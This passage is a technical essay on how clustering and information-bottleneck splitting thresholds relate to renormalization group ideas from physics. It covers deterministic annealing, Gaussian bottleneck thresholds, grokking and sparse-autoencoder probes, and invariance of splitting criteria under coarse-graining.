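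*Bayesian renormalization* has a more exact notion of scale. It starts from the Fisher information $I$, which measures how strongly a model's predictions change when one of its parameters changes. With $n$ independent examples, a small shift $\delta$ in that parameter becomes detectable roughly when

$$n I \delta^2 \approx 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nI}}.$$

Coarse-graining here means treating parameter values as the same when they are too close together for the available examples to distinguish. Directions with little Fisher information drop out first, as irrelevant couplings do in a magnet. Learning runs in the opposite direction, from coarse to fine, because more examples reveal smaller differences.

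Of these maps, this one has the most useful control parameter, because experimenters can vary the amount of data and it strongly affects when grokking occurs. Nanda and colleagues, however, kept the amount of data fixed in their run. The formula is also smooth, since quadrupling the number of examples halves the smallest detectable difference and no value of $n$ is special. A sudden change would require either that many directions become detectable at nearly the same point or that the network amplify a distinction once the data could support it.

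## Splitting: how an information criterion produces sudden new distinctions

In Bayesian renormalization, resolution improves smoothly with data. This smooth change can still produce a jump when several parts of a model coincide in the best solution. The parts remain identical over a range of trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy, then separate at a definite value of the trade-off, the *splitting threshold*. The simplest example is a clustering algorithm.

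### One cluster becomes two

Clustering replaces many data points with a few representative centres. In *deterministic annealing*, which Rose (1991) introduced in *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a point $x$ belongs to the centre $\mu_j$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-|x-\mu_j|^2/T}$. At a high "temperature" $T$, every point belongs almost equally to every centre. As $T$ approaches zero, each point belongs only to the nearest one. At each temperature, the algorithm places the centres so as to minimize

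$$F = -T \sum_i \ln \sum_j e^{-|x_i - \mu_j|^2/T}.$$

This has the form of a free energy: the total squared distance from points to centres, minus $T$ times the entropy of the assignments. The algorithm finds the minimum at high $T$, then lowers $T$ in small steps and tracks the minimum as it changes.

At high temperature the minimum has all the centres at the mean of the data, $\bar x$. To see when this stops being stable, take two centres and move them apart to $\bar x \pm \varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a direction of unit length. For small $\varepsilon$ and $n$ data points,

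$$\frac{F}{n} = \text{const} + \varepsilon^2\Big(1 - \frac{2v}{T}\Big) + \frac{4 m_4}{3T^3}\,\varepsilon^4 + \dots,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the data along $u$ and $m_4$ is the mean fourth power of their distance from $\bar x$ along $u$. If $T$ is above $2v$, separating the centres raises $F$. If $T$ is below $2v$, separating them lowers it. The first direction to become unstable is the one along which the data vary most, and the variance in that direction is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the data's covariance matrix. The critical temperature is therefore

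$$T_c = 2\lambda_{\max}.$$

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, derives this condition for any number of coincident centres. The same condition then applies to each new cluster, using the covariance of the points in that cluster. Only the first threshold follows directly from the data. Later thresholds depend on how the points have divided among the clusters by then, and the 1991 thesis computes them approximately.

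If half the data sit at $+a$ and half at $-a$, the algebra is short enough to do in full. Then $T_c = 2a^2$, and the two centres settle at $\pm ma$, where

$$m = \tanh\Big(\frac{T_c}{T}\,m\Big).$$

This is the equation for the magnetization of the Curie-Weiss magnet. The distance between the centres grows from zero as the square root of $T_c - T$, so the exponent is the mean-field value of one half. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) plots the same behaviour for 200 points in two groups around $\pm 2$. Both centres stay at the mean until the threshold and then move smoothly apart.

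The condition gives the temperature at which the single cluster becomes unstable, but a better solution can first appear at a different temperature. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* proves that the single cluster is the only solution when $T$ exceeds twice the squared diameter of the data, a bound that can be far above $T_c$. With three or more centres and data skewed along $u$, the expansion also contains an $\varepsilon^3$ term, and the centres can then jump a finite distance apart. Rose omits terms beyond the second order and calls them of minimal practical importance, but they determine whether a split is continuous.

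A threshold also does not guarantee that the data contain separate groups. Even a single round cloud of points has a variance, so its centres split once the temperature is low enough. Rose's example with six Gaussian clouds had six clusters at $1/T = 0.035$ and 19 at $1/T = 0.06$. Once $T$ falls to the level set by a cloud's width, no direction is preferred and the cloud breaks up in many directions at once.

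Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020), in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*, distinguished the two kinds of split. They annealed 25 centres on artificial data with five clusters and tracked, for each centre, the ratio of the largest variance of the points it represented to the variance that the annealing imposed. A split of either kind occurs when this ratio reaches 1. The ratio then falls if the centres move to different clusters, because each now represents a smaller group, but keeps rising if they split within one cluster.

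### Compression against prediction

The clustering threshold depends only on how the data are spread. Lin and colleagues argued that coarse-graining also requires deciding which features to keep. In the *information bottleneck*, a second variable, such as a label, determines which ones are kept.

Its basic quantity is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

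$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

This is the relative entropy between the joint distribution and the one that $X$ and $Z$ would have if they were independent. It is zero when they are independent and $\ln 2$ (one bit) when $Z$ copies a fair coin toss $X$.

In *The information bottleneck method*, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed to encode an input $X$ as a representation $Z$ that keeps information about a target $Y$ and discards the rest. The encoder is a set of probabilities $p(z|x)$, chosen to minimize

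$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z).$$

The first term penalizes storing details of the input, and the second rewards predicting the target. The trade-off parameter $\beta$ is unrelated to the critical exponent of the same name. Since $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, it cannot contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$. For $\beta \le 1$, the reward therefore never exceeds the penalty, and the best representation ignores the input.

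For Gaussian variables this range is wider. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, show that the best representation is then a noisy multiple of the input, $Z = aX + \text{noise}$, and the noise can have variance 1. The two terms become

$$I(X;Z) = \tfrac12 \ln(1 + a^2), \qquad I(Y;Z) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1 + a^2}{1 + a^2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

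For small $a$ the objective is about $\tfrac12 a^2 (1 - \beta\rho^2)$. It is positive, so that any encoding costs more than it earns, until $\beta$ reaches

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

For a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is $\beta_c = 4$. Above it, the minimum is at $a^2 = (\beta\rho^2 - 1)/(1 - \rho^2)$, or $(\beta - 4)/3$. At $\beta = 3.9$ the best representation contains no information about $X$, while at $\beta = 4.3$ it has $a \approx 0.32$. The magnitude of $a$ again grows as the square root of $\beta - \beta_c$, and $+a$ and $-a$ are equally good.

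When $X$ has several components, Chechik and colleagues find a series of thresholds in $\beta$, given by $1/(1-\lambda_i)$. Each $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of the variance of $X$ along one direction that remains after $Y$ is known. In a two-component example where this fraction is 0.95, the threshold is 20. As $\beta$ rises past each threshold, the representation gains one direction, starting with the one that best predicts $Y$. Each direction enters with zero weight, so the encoder changes continuously even though the number of dimensions increases in whole steps.

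A physicist could reasonably call this a second-order transition, as *The information bottleneck method* does. If the minimum of the objective is treated as the free energy, the first derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $-I(Y;Z)$. At the threshold, $I(Y;Z)$ starts to rise from zero with a finite slope, so the first derivative is continuous and the second jumps. The jump is not visible in the smooth curve that Chechik and colleagues get by plotting the information about $Y$ against the information about $X$, without $\beta$ on either axis.

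The thresholds depend more on the data's statistics than on the choice of information measure. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) replaces mutual information with the Rényi and Jeffreys families of measures and finds different optimal encoders but the same critical values of $\beta$. The critical values match because, for very weak representations, all these measures are proportional to the same quadratic expression, and the constant of proportionality cancels between the two terms of the objective.

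### Thresholds for new classes

Images and labels are not Gaussian, and after the first threshold the representation is no longer trivial, so later thresholds need a more general condition. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, get one from the second variation, the counterpart for functions of a second derivative. They change the best encoder slightly, from $p(z|x)$ to $p(z|x)\,[1 + \varepsilon\, r(z|x)]$, and look at the $\varepsilon^2$ term in the objective:

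$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\big[(A - C) - \beta(B - C)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the average of $r^2$. For $B$, one first averages $r$ over inputs that have the same label and the same code $z$, and then squares. For $C$, one first averages over all inputs with the same code, whatever their labels. The encoder is stable as long as no change $r$ makes the bracket negative, which means that $\beta$ must not exceed

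$$G = \min_r \frac{A - C}{B - C}.$$

A transition occurs where the best encoder at a given $\beta$ has $G = \beta$. The ratio is small when $r$ varies little among inputs with the same label and a lot between inputs with different labels. The first change to become favourable therefore separates classes that the encoder had merged.

Wu and Fischer also show that, under mild conditions, $G = 1/\rho_r^2$, where $\rho_r$ is the largest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the label once the existing code is known. For the single pair of Gaussian variables and an empty code, this correlation is $\rho$, so the condition reduces to $\beta_c = 1/\rho^2$. For classification, they conjecture that the number of transitions is at most the number of classes minus one, because each transition separates at least one class from the rest.

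To predict the thresholds for a data set, they trained an ordinary classifier to estimate the probability of each label for each input. An iterative algorithm then found the best code at a given $\beta$, computed $G$, and used it as the next $\beta$, repeating until the two agreed. They added random errors to the image labels, partly to control how hard each class was. Without these errors, each input fully determines its label, so the correlation is 1 and all the thresholds merge at $\beta = 1$.

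| Data | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, three labels | 2 transitions | 2, at the predicted values |
| MNIST, four handwritten digits | 3 transitions | Two match the start of learning for a class; the third class starts early |
| CIFAR10, ten kinds of object | 9 transitions | Many visible ones match; later ones appear to be missed |

The match in the first row mainly checks the mathematics, because the same iterative algorithm computed the exact best codes for both columns. The MNIST test is more demanding, and its networks learned the classes in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from the least label noise to the most, as the theory requires. Wu and Fischer suggest that class 1 started early because practical networks minimize an approximation to the information-bottleneck objective.

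For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with 20% of the labels noisy, Wu (2020), in *Intelligence, physics and information*, reports that the first threshold was predicted at 1.0483 and observed at 1.048, which is impressive agreement for real images. The evidence for later thresholds is weaker. Wu and Fischer identified the observed transitions by eye, and several predicted ones lie so close together that some would fall near a visible bend by chance. The lack of predicted transitions between 1.21 and 1.61 is more informative, because both information terms rise smoothly there. The total of nine transitions is also what their conjecture allows for ten classes.

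Each point on these curves comes from a separate network, trained from a random start at its own fixed $\beta$. In Wu's runs on the digits 0 and 1 with 20% label noise, networks trained at $\beta$ below 3.25 learned nothing. An empty representation was the best one at those values, so longer training would not have changed the result.

### From a dial to training time

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tries to turn the clustering threshold into an event during training. He attaches a probe to the encoder, the part of a network that converts inputs into internal vectors $z$. The probe models these vectors as a mixture of $K$ round Gaussian clouds of equal width, and it is passive, which means that fitting it does not affect the encoder. Its precision, also written $\beta$, is one over the variance of a cloud and corresponds to $2/T$ in deterministic annealing. When all the clouds sit at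 the mean of the vectors, the curvature of the probe's loss for moving them apart is

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\big(1 - \beta\sigma_i^2\big),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $z$ along its $i$th principal direction. The first curvature to become negative does so at

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}\, z)}.$$

This is the earlier threshold in different units, except that the probe now adjusts $\beta$ as it learns, and the encoder changes $\beta_c$ as it spreads its vectors out.

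For the separation $\varepsilon$ of the clouds near the threshold, Yang uses the equation

$$\dot\varepsilon = (\beta - \beta_c)\,\varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon^3 + \text{noise},$$

with $\alpha$ positive. Below $\beta_c$ any separation shrinks to zero. Above it, zero is unstable and there are two stable values, $\pm\sqrt{(\beta-\beta_c)/\alpha}$. Mathematicians call this a *pitchfork bifurcation*, after the shape of the diagram. Immediately after the crossing, a small separation grows at a rate of only $\beta - \beta_c$, so a visible change can come well after the instability.

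Yang proves that $\beta$ and $\beta_c$ must cross at some point, but assumes most of the conclusion by assuming that the precision $\beta$ starts below its critical value $\beta_c$ and eventually stays above it. The starting precision is also a setting of the probe. In an untrained image network on CIFAR10, $\beta$ was already about 50 times $\beta_c$.

#### Early signs in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions, or *atoms*, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single atoms will correspond to recognizable concepts. Yang trained one with 2,048 atoms for 20,000 steps on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. For each atom, he took the 100 words or word fragments that activated it most strongly. He then measured the atom's *purity*, the share of those 100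 that belonged to their most common part of speech.

At step 1,000, he ranked the atoms by purity. The top tenth ended training with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47. The average for all active atoms was 0.58, which is a better baseline than the 0.22 that randomly chosen words would give. The correlation between an atom's purity at a given step and its final purity rose from 0.03 at step 46 to 0.16 at step 261, where Yang places the bifurcation, and to 0.41 at step 1,000. The step-1,000 correlation stayed between 0.37 and 0.51 when he compared only atoms that respond to words of similar frequency, and it was positive for dictionaries from 256 to 8,192 atoms.

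Early purity is therefore a useful predictor, and it appears at about the time the theory suggests. However, the result does not distinguish a pitchfork from gradual specialization, since atoms that specialize gradually from different starting points would also increasingly resemble their final states. The correlation kept rising, to 0.88 at step 10,000, which is consistent with gradual specialization. Yang says the theory predicts the correlation's sign but not its size.

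#### Grokking as a delayed escape

Yang also applied the probe to a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, in a setup based on that of Nanda and colleagues. In the main configuration, $\beta$ crossed $\beta_c$ at about step 37, the network had memorized its training sums by about step 250, and it generalized at about step 8,900. He interprets the long delay as an escape, driven by weight decay, from a state that had been unstable almost from the start.

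He varied weight decay over a factor of ten, with three runs at each of six values. The average time to generalize rose from 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 at 0.1, and he fitted

$$\tau_{\text{esc}} \propto (\text{weight decay})^{-1.23}.$$

Yang presents this as an empirical fit, not a prediction of the theory. The fit is somewhat looser than the agreement he reports, which is within about 10% at every value. At a weight decay of 0.2, it gives 65,000 steps, while the runs averaged 88,000, though with a large spread. The exponent 1.23 is also not a critical exponent in the sense used for magnets, because the time grows as weight decay approaches zero, rather than a threshold that an experimenter has to find.

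A simpler explanation for most of this trend is that old weights had to decay before the networks could generalize. With Yang's learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of $e$ in $1{,}000/\text{(weight decay)}$ steps. The networks generalized after about 9 such periods at the strongest weight decay and about 15 at the weakest. If this delay were the only factor, the exponent would be 1.

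The crossing does little to explain the delay. It came at step 36 or 37 with weight decays of 1.0, 0.3 and zero, even though the networks without weight decay did not generalize at all. The runs without weight decay also ended with the highest ratio of $\beta$ to $\beta_c$. But they stopped at 50,000 steps, which is too early to show that such networks never generalize, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 needed almost three times as long.

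The pitchfork equation also gives the wrong reason for a long plateau. Growth is slow only when $\beta$ is close to $\beta_c$, but by step 100 the ratio was already about 20. Yang therefore adds a force from the network's own loss, which holds the network near the memorizing solution. The explanation then depends mostly on this force, which the probe does not measure. In addition, $\varepsilon$ describes the probe's clouds, while the plateau appears in a measure of how tightly the encoder's vectors cluster by answer. Such a measure can stay flat while the encoder changes a great deal, as in the run of Nanda and colleagues.

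### Is a split a critical phenomenon?

A split has several of the features listed for the magnet. The separation of the centres is an order parameter, temperature or $\beta$ is a control parameter, and the solution breaks a symmetry, since either centre could have moved in either direction. Convergence also slows down near the threshold. For the data at $\pm a$, each pass of the clustering algorithm multiplies a small separation by $T_c/T$, so at 1% above the critical temperature it takes about 100 passes to reduce the separation by a factor of $e$. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives a similar formula for a two-valued target. The convergence time is proportional to $1/(1 - \beta\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_2$ is an eigenvalue of the linearized problem, and it diverges at the threshold. Agmon, Benger and colleagues also argue that the number of iterations diverges near such transitions.

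Physicists call this *critical slowing down*. In a magnet with short-range forces, it accompanies a diverging correlation length, because larger and larger regions have to flip together. In the clustering problem, which has no such regions, it happens because the loss has become flat in one direction, and any algorithm that follows the slope moves slowly there.

The exponent of one half is no better evidence, because almost any smooth theory with a symmetric order parameter gives it. The equations for a split also leave out the fluctuations that move the two-dimensional Ising model's exponents away from their mean-field values.

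Splitting and physical phase transitions differ most clearly in how they depend on system size. A magnet with finitely many spins has no sharp transition, but a data set of just two points, at $+a$ and $-a$, splits at exactly $T = 2a^2$. The split is sharp because the method minimizes over the positions of the centres, and the minimum of a smooth function can have a kink as a parameter varies. In the Curie-Weiss magnet, the same minimization is justified only in the limit of many spins. Adding more data of the same kind to a clustering problem makes the estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$ more precise but does not sharpen the split, so finite-size scaling does not apply.

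Some other large system could still supply the missing ingredients. For example, a network's width might average out noise as the number of spins does. The splitting condition would then be the mean-field part of a fuller theory. That theory would also need a coarse-graining map, and it would matter whether the threshold stays the same when the map merges variables.

For learning transitions, the more immediate difficulty is that nobody varies $\beta$ during ordinary training. Wu and Fischer note that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the bottleneck reduces to maximum likelihood, the usual objective for training a classifier. By that standard, an ordinary network is past every threshold from its first step, and each distinction that the data support would already improve the objective. The theory of thresholds can then predict which distinctions the final network should contain, and perhaps suggest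 their order, but the delay before the network learns them has to come from the training dynamics, for instance from slow escape near a saddle point of the loss.

A threshold could still set the timing if training changed the effective trade-off, as Yang proposes. One could test this by measuring the curvature of the network's own loss, rather than a probe's, along the direction in which the new distinction forms. If a split causes the jump, that curvature should be positive during the plateau and turn negative shortly before the test loss falls. If it is negative from the start, the network is already past the threshold and is only slow to leave the plateau.

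## Invariance conditions on a splitting criterion

A magnet's phase does not depend on how finely one describes it. In the Migdal-Kadanoff calculation, a coupling that starts below the fixed point stays below it under coarse-graining, so the magnet is disordered at every level of description. If a split is the same kind of event, the rule that predicts whether a new distinction forms should give the same result for the original variables and the coarse-grained ones.

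The test has a strict version, in which the threshold keeps its value, and a looser one, in which the threshold may change as long as the trade-off parameter changes with it by a known rule. RG requires only the looser version. Under Lin and colleagues' working definition, each step may change the parameters of the energy function but not its form.

No standard RG-invariant criterion for splitting seems to exist. The nearest proposals mostly concern what a coarse-graining step may discard. *Renormalization Group-Motivated Learning* (2023) suggests merging variables so that mutual information changes as little as possible, but notes that this quantity diverges because an exact function of a continuous variable shares infinitely many bits with it. *Categorical Representation Learning and RG flow operators for algorithmic classifiers* (2022) describes the principle that discarded variables should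 look like independent noise, with minimal mutual information among them.

*Fruit of Preterition*, an informal blog post, looks for a gap in the singular values of a matrix that links a network's outputs to its weights. The gap is the same whether one groups inputs or weights, because both sides of the matrix share the same singular values. This invariance is real, but it concerns a change of viewpoint that discards no detail.

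Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and Marsili (2024), in *Abstraction requires breadth*, define a flow in which each step retrains a representation on a wider range of data with the same number of bits. The representation therefore gives up fine distinctions, such as the one between whales and dolphins, to make room for broad ones. They show that the flow has a single fixed point, and in their experiments the deep layers of trained networks came closer to it as the data became broader. The finished representation is invariant under this step, but the theory has no threshold at which one category becomes two.

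### Relabelling, grouping and discarding

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that reversibly relabelling the input $X$ never changes the information bottleneck's threshold. For example, the threshold is the same for photographs and their negatives, and for lengths in metres and in feet, because mutual information depends on the probabilities of values and not on the values themselves.

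Grouping is different. Claude Shannon built his definition of entropy on a rule for it. Three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Merge the last two and 1 bit remains, while the merged pair hides 1 further bit half of the time, which makes up the total. If $T$ is a grouping of the values of $X$, the corresponding rule for information about a target $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).$$

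The last term is the information about $Y$ that remains in the details within the groups. The equation holds for every grouping, so it cannot be used to choose one.

This last term is never negative, by the *data-processing inequality*, because discarding detail can lose information about $Y$ but cannot create any. Coarse-graining therefore never lowers the bottleneck threshold, because any code made from $T$ could also be made from $X$, with the same storage and the same predictions.

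The threshold does not move if $T$ is *sufficient* for $Y$, meaning that the last term is zero. Any code for $X$ can then be turned into a code for $T$ by drawing at random an $X$ consistent with $T$ and encoding that. The new code predicts $Y$ as well as the old one and stores no more information. The two problems therefore have the same best trade-off at every $\beta$, so all their thresholds agree. Without sufficiency, the first threshold can still stay the same, for instance if the step removes only a weaker, independent feature, but then a later one moves or disappears.

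For time series, *causal states* provide a ready-made sufficient description. Each causal state groups all pasts that lead to the same predictions, and using these states instead of the full pasts gives the same thresholds for predicting the future.

Wu interprets the inverse of the threshold as the largest ratio of information about $Y$ to information about $X$ that any code can reach. This ratio is at least the square of the largest correlation between a function of $X$ and a function of $Y$, and it can be larger. A non-empty code can therefore become worthwhile at a lower $\beta$ than the one at which the empty code becomes unstable. A sufficient coarse-graining preserves both values of $\beta$.

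### Four noisy copies

Let $Y$ be a Gaussian variable with variance 1, and let $X$ consist of four copies of $Y$, each with its own independent noise of variance 3. Averaging $b$ copies reduces the noise to $3/b$, so the squared correlation with $Y$ is $1/(1 + 3/b)$, and the bottleneck threshold, one over that, is

$$\beta_c = 1 + \frac{3}{b}.$$

The table compares it with the threshold $1/\lambda_{\max}$ from Yang's clustering probe, which depends only on the covariance of the data.

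| What is left of $X$ | Bottleneck threshold | Covariance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All four copies | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| Two averages of two copies | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| One average of four copies | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| Two copies, the others deleted | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| One copy, the others deleted | 4 | 0.25 |
| All four copies, doubled in scale | 1.75 | 0.036 |

Averaging the copies in pairs, and then averaging those averages, is a small RG procedure that keeps the bottleneck threshold at 1.75 at each step. The average is sufficient because the differences between the copies contain only noise. Deleting copies instead reduces the number of variables by the same amount but raises the threshold.

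Averaging is not always safe, though. Take two copies with noise variances of 1 and 9. The best combination weights them 9 to 1 and has a threshold of 1.9. A plain average has a threshold of 3.5, which is worse than the threshold of 2 from discarding the noisier copy.

The covariance threshold changes in every row. Doubling the scale of the data cuts it to a quarter, although only the units have changed. Merging copies without loss and deleting them both raise it, so it does not distinguish the two. Dividing each sum of two copies by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 fixes part of the problem, because it keeps the threshold at 1/7 through both rounds of merging. Physicists include a rescaling in every RG step for much the same reason.

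A network provides no such convention. Doubling the weights and offsets going into a layer of rectified linear units and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, but it quadruples the layer's covariance and divides its threshold by four. A probe at a fixed precision could therefore find a split in one version of the network and not the other. The criterion also responds to variance from any source. If we add a fifth input to the example, pure noise with variance 10, the first split under the covariance rule follows the noise, while the bottleneck threshold stays at 1.75.

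### How much invariance is too much

A criterion can also be invariant under too many transformations. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a bar chart with two groups of bars separated by a gap. Measures of information depend only on the heights of the bars, so shuffling the bars destroys the gap but leaves every such measure unchanged. None of these measures can therefore identify the gap as the natural place to divide the data.

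The same problem affects methods that choose clusters to maximize the mutual information between the data and the cluster labels. Suppose the data are spread evenly over two separate intervals, with a third of the points in one and two thirds in the other. Dividing them at the gap gives 0.92 bits. Cutting through the larger interval so that each side has half the points gives 1 bit, so these methods choose that cut. Ver Steeg and colleagues found that the natural division scored higher in small samples, because estimates of information are poor near a boundary that runs through densely packed points. This advantage vanished with more data. They suspect that earlier successes of these methods were due to this estimation error.

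Their own proposal comes closest to an explicit invariance condition on a split. For a cluster label $C$, Shannon's grouping rule requires $H(X) = H(C) + H(X|C)$, where $H$ is the entropy. True entropies satisfy this for any partition, but estimates from a finite sample generally do not. Ver Steeg and colleagues estimate entropy from the distances between neighbouring points, and the violation of the rule then becomes

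$$\frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{\bar\varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon_i},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data, $N$ the number of points, $\varepsilon_i$ the distance from point $i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour, and $\bar\varepsilon_i$ the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour within its own cluster. The sum is zero if every point's nearest $k$ neighbours share its cluster, and positive if the boundary separates close neighbours. They choose the partition that violates the rule least.

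For any fixed partition, the violation fades as the sample grows, so the score sums it over random thinnings of the data, from dense to sparse. A good split has to remain consistent as the sample gets coarser. The score does not depend on units, since doubling all distances leaves each ratio unchanged, but it depends on which points are neighbours, so it can detect a gap. It recovered the natural clusters in artificial data even with large samples, and was competitive on standard data sets. It is incomplete as a splitting criterion in the RG sense because it ranks finished partitions and has no flow and no critical value of a control parameter.

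The bottleneck avoids the problem of the shuffled bars by using a target $Y$, since shuffling the inputs does no harm if each one keeps its label. A magnet has no labels, so using the bottleneck in physics requires a target from another source.

### The rest of the system as the target

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, define the target using the magnet itself. They divide the lattice into a small block $V$, a buffer zone around it, and the environment $E$ beyond the buffer. The coarse variable $H$ is the (possibly random) function of the block that maximizes the *real-space mutual information* $I(H;E)$. The buffer keeps $H$ from recording local correlations that die out within a few sites. Maximizing $I(H;E)$ answers the objection of Lin and colleagues that somebody has to decide which features matter, because it defines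 large-scale features as those that are informative about distant parts of the lattice.

For a 2 × 2 block of the planar Ising model and a single coarse variable, their algorithm gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's block spin. They then applied it to 128 × 128 lattices for up to four steps. Lattices that started below the critical temperature became colder and those above it became hotter, as they should under RG. The machines of Iso and colleagues instead moved towards the critical temperature. The point where the flow divides matched the critical temperature to within 1%, and the estimated exponent $\nu$ was 1.0 ± 0.15, against an exact value of 1.

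A harder test used dimers, dominoes that cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one. The right variables for RG here resemble electric fields rather than the dimers themselves, and physicists find them through a separate mathematical mapping. The algorithm found these fields from samples alone. It also gave no weight to pairs of strongly coupled spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as a regular but irrelevant pattern. RBMs trained in the usual way found patterns orthogonal to the correct ones, and the two physicists conclude that such training does not in general perform RG.

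*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proved that a step that retains all of this information does not increase the range of the interactions, whereas exact decimation of the square lattice does. *Statistical Physics through the Lens of Real-Space Mutual Information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm based on newer machine-learning estimates of information.

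A coarse-graining step is perfect when the variables it keeps are a sufficient statistic for the region's surroundings. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (Chen, 2026) uses this condition in a form that also covers quantum systems. In this form, coarse-graining a region preserves its mutual information with everything outside exactly when some operation on that region alone can restore the original state. For an ordinary magnet, the operation redraws the discarded spins at random, given the ones that remain. This works on a chain, where the two end spins of a block carry all of the block's information about its surroundings. It fails for a 2 × 2 block of the planar model, because all four spins interact with spins outside the block and one block spin cannot carry all their information. Exact invariance is therefore rare, even among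 magnets.

### When the bottleneck finds the relevant operator

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, by Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, provides the strongest link between splitting thresholds and RG. It applies the full information bottleneck, with trade-off parameter $\beta$, to a magnet on a long cylinder of circumference $L$, where a buffer of length $L_B$ separates the block from the environment.

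Any correlation between the two has to cross the buffer slice by slice, and each slice weakens every pattern of fluctuation by a fixed factor. After a wide buffer, only the slowest-decaying pattern matters. At a critical point this pattern corresponds to the operator (the local observable) with the lowest *scaling dimension* $\Delta_1$. A low scaling dimension means slow decay with distance, and also strong relevance in the RG sense. If $\epsilon$ is the fraction of this pattern that survives the crossing, the first threshold is

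$$\beta_{c} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2} = e^{4\pi\Delta_1 L_B/L}.$$

This is the rule $1/\rho^2$ again, with $\epsilon$ as the correlation. Just above the threshold, the best code depends on the block only through the strength of that one pattern. In the planar Ising model, the pattern is the magnetization, with $\Delta_1 = 1/8$, so a buffer as long as the circumference gives a threshold of about 4.8. The same formula gives about 290,000 for the local energy, with $\Delta = 1$, so a wide buffer isolates the most relevant operator very effectively.

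Gordon and colleagues derived this for systems with short-range interactions, in the limit of a wide buffer. They also solved the bottleneck equations numerically for the critical Ising model, and both the threshold and the code agreed closely with their prediction. They used a cylinder with a circumference of only three sites, so the agreement tests the algebra of the encoder more than the exponential formula, which requires a large circumference.

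The split itself is not the magnet's phase transition. As $\beta$ rises the magnet stays at the same temperature, and the symmetry that breaks is the one between interchangeable code labels. A bottleneck threshold exists away from criticality too, as the Ising chain shows. For a block and an environment $r$ sites apart, the correlation of $(\tanh K)^r$ gives

$$\beta_c = (\tanh K)^{-2r}.$$

With $K = 1$ and distance $r = 4$, the threshold is 8.8. One decimation step changes $K$ to 0.66 and $r$ to 2, and a second changes them to 0.35 and 1. The threshold is still 8.8 after each step. The criterion therefore passes the strict test under a genuine RG transformation, even though the model has no phase transition at any positive temperature.

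Whether a system is critical can be seen from how the threshold changes with length at fixed coupling. In the chain, doubling the distance from 4 to 8 squares the threshold, raising it to 78. On the critical cylinder, the threshold depends on length only through the ratio $L_B/L$, so doubling every length leaves it unchanged. A claim that some split is critical would need evidence of this invariance.

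### A lossy step with a known rule

A chapter of Kline's (2025) doctoral thesis in physics, based on work with Stephanie Palmer, relates the Gaussian bottleneck to the non-perturbative renormalization group. Non-perturbative renormalization methods suppress fluctuations gradually with a soft cutoff, whereas decimation removes them outright. A Gaussian bottleneck similarly adds noise to each feature, which completely obscures the weakest ones. Kline and Palmer show that the two procedures map onto each other, and that one optimal compression followed by another is again optimal.

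The formula of Chechik and colleagues for the best Gaussian code gives the rule of combination. Compressing at $\beta_1$ and then compressing the result at $\beta_2$ is equivalent to a single compression at $\beta$, where

$$1 - \frac1\beta = \Big(1 - \frac1{\beta_1}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac1{\beta_2}\Big).$$

Compressing once at $\beta_1 = 7$ keeps a feature whose threshold is 4 but halves its squared correlation with the target, which raises its threshold to 8 in the compressed data. The strict test therefore fails, but the looser one passes, because a second compression keeps the feature only if $\beta_2$ exceeds 8, which is exactly when the formula gives a combined $\beta$ above 4. The same rule applies to every feature and leaves the order of the thresholds unchanged.

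This result is the closest of those on splitting to the change from $K$ to $K'$ in a magnet. It is limited by its Gaussian assumption, under which fluctuations at different scales do not interact, unlike in the planar Ising model.

### From ideal codes to trained networks

Invariance counts against a covariance threshold in raw units and favours criteria tied to a target. It does not narrow the choice to one rule, however, because the Rényi and Jeffreys versions of the Gaussian bottleneck have the same critical values as the original.

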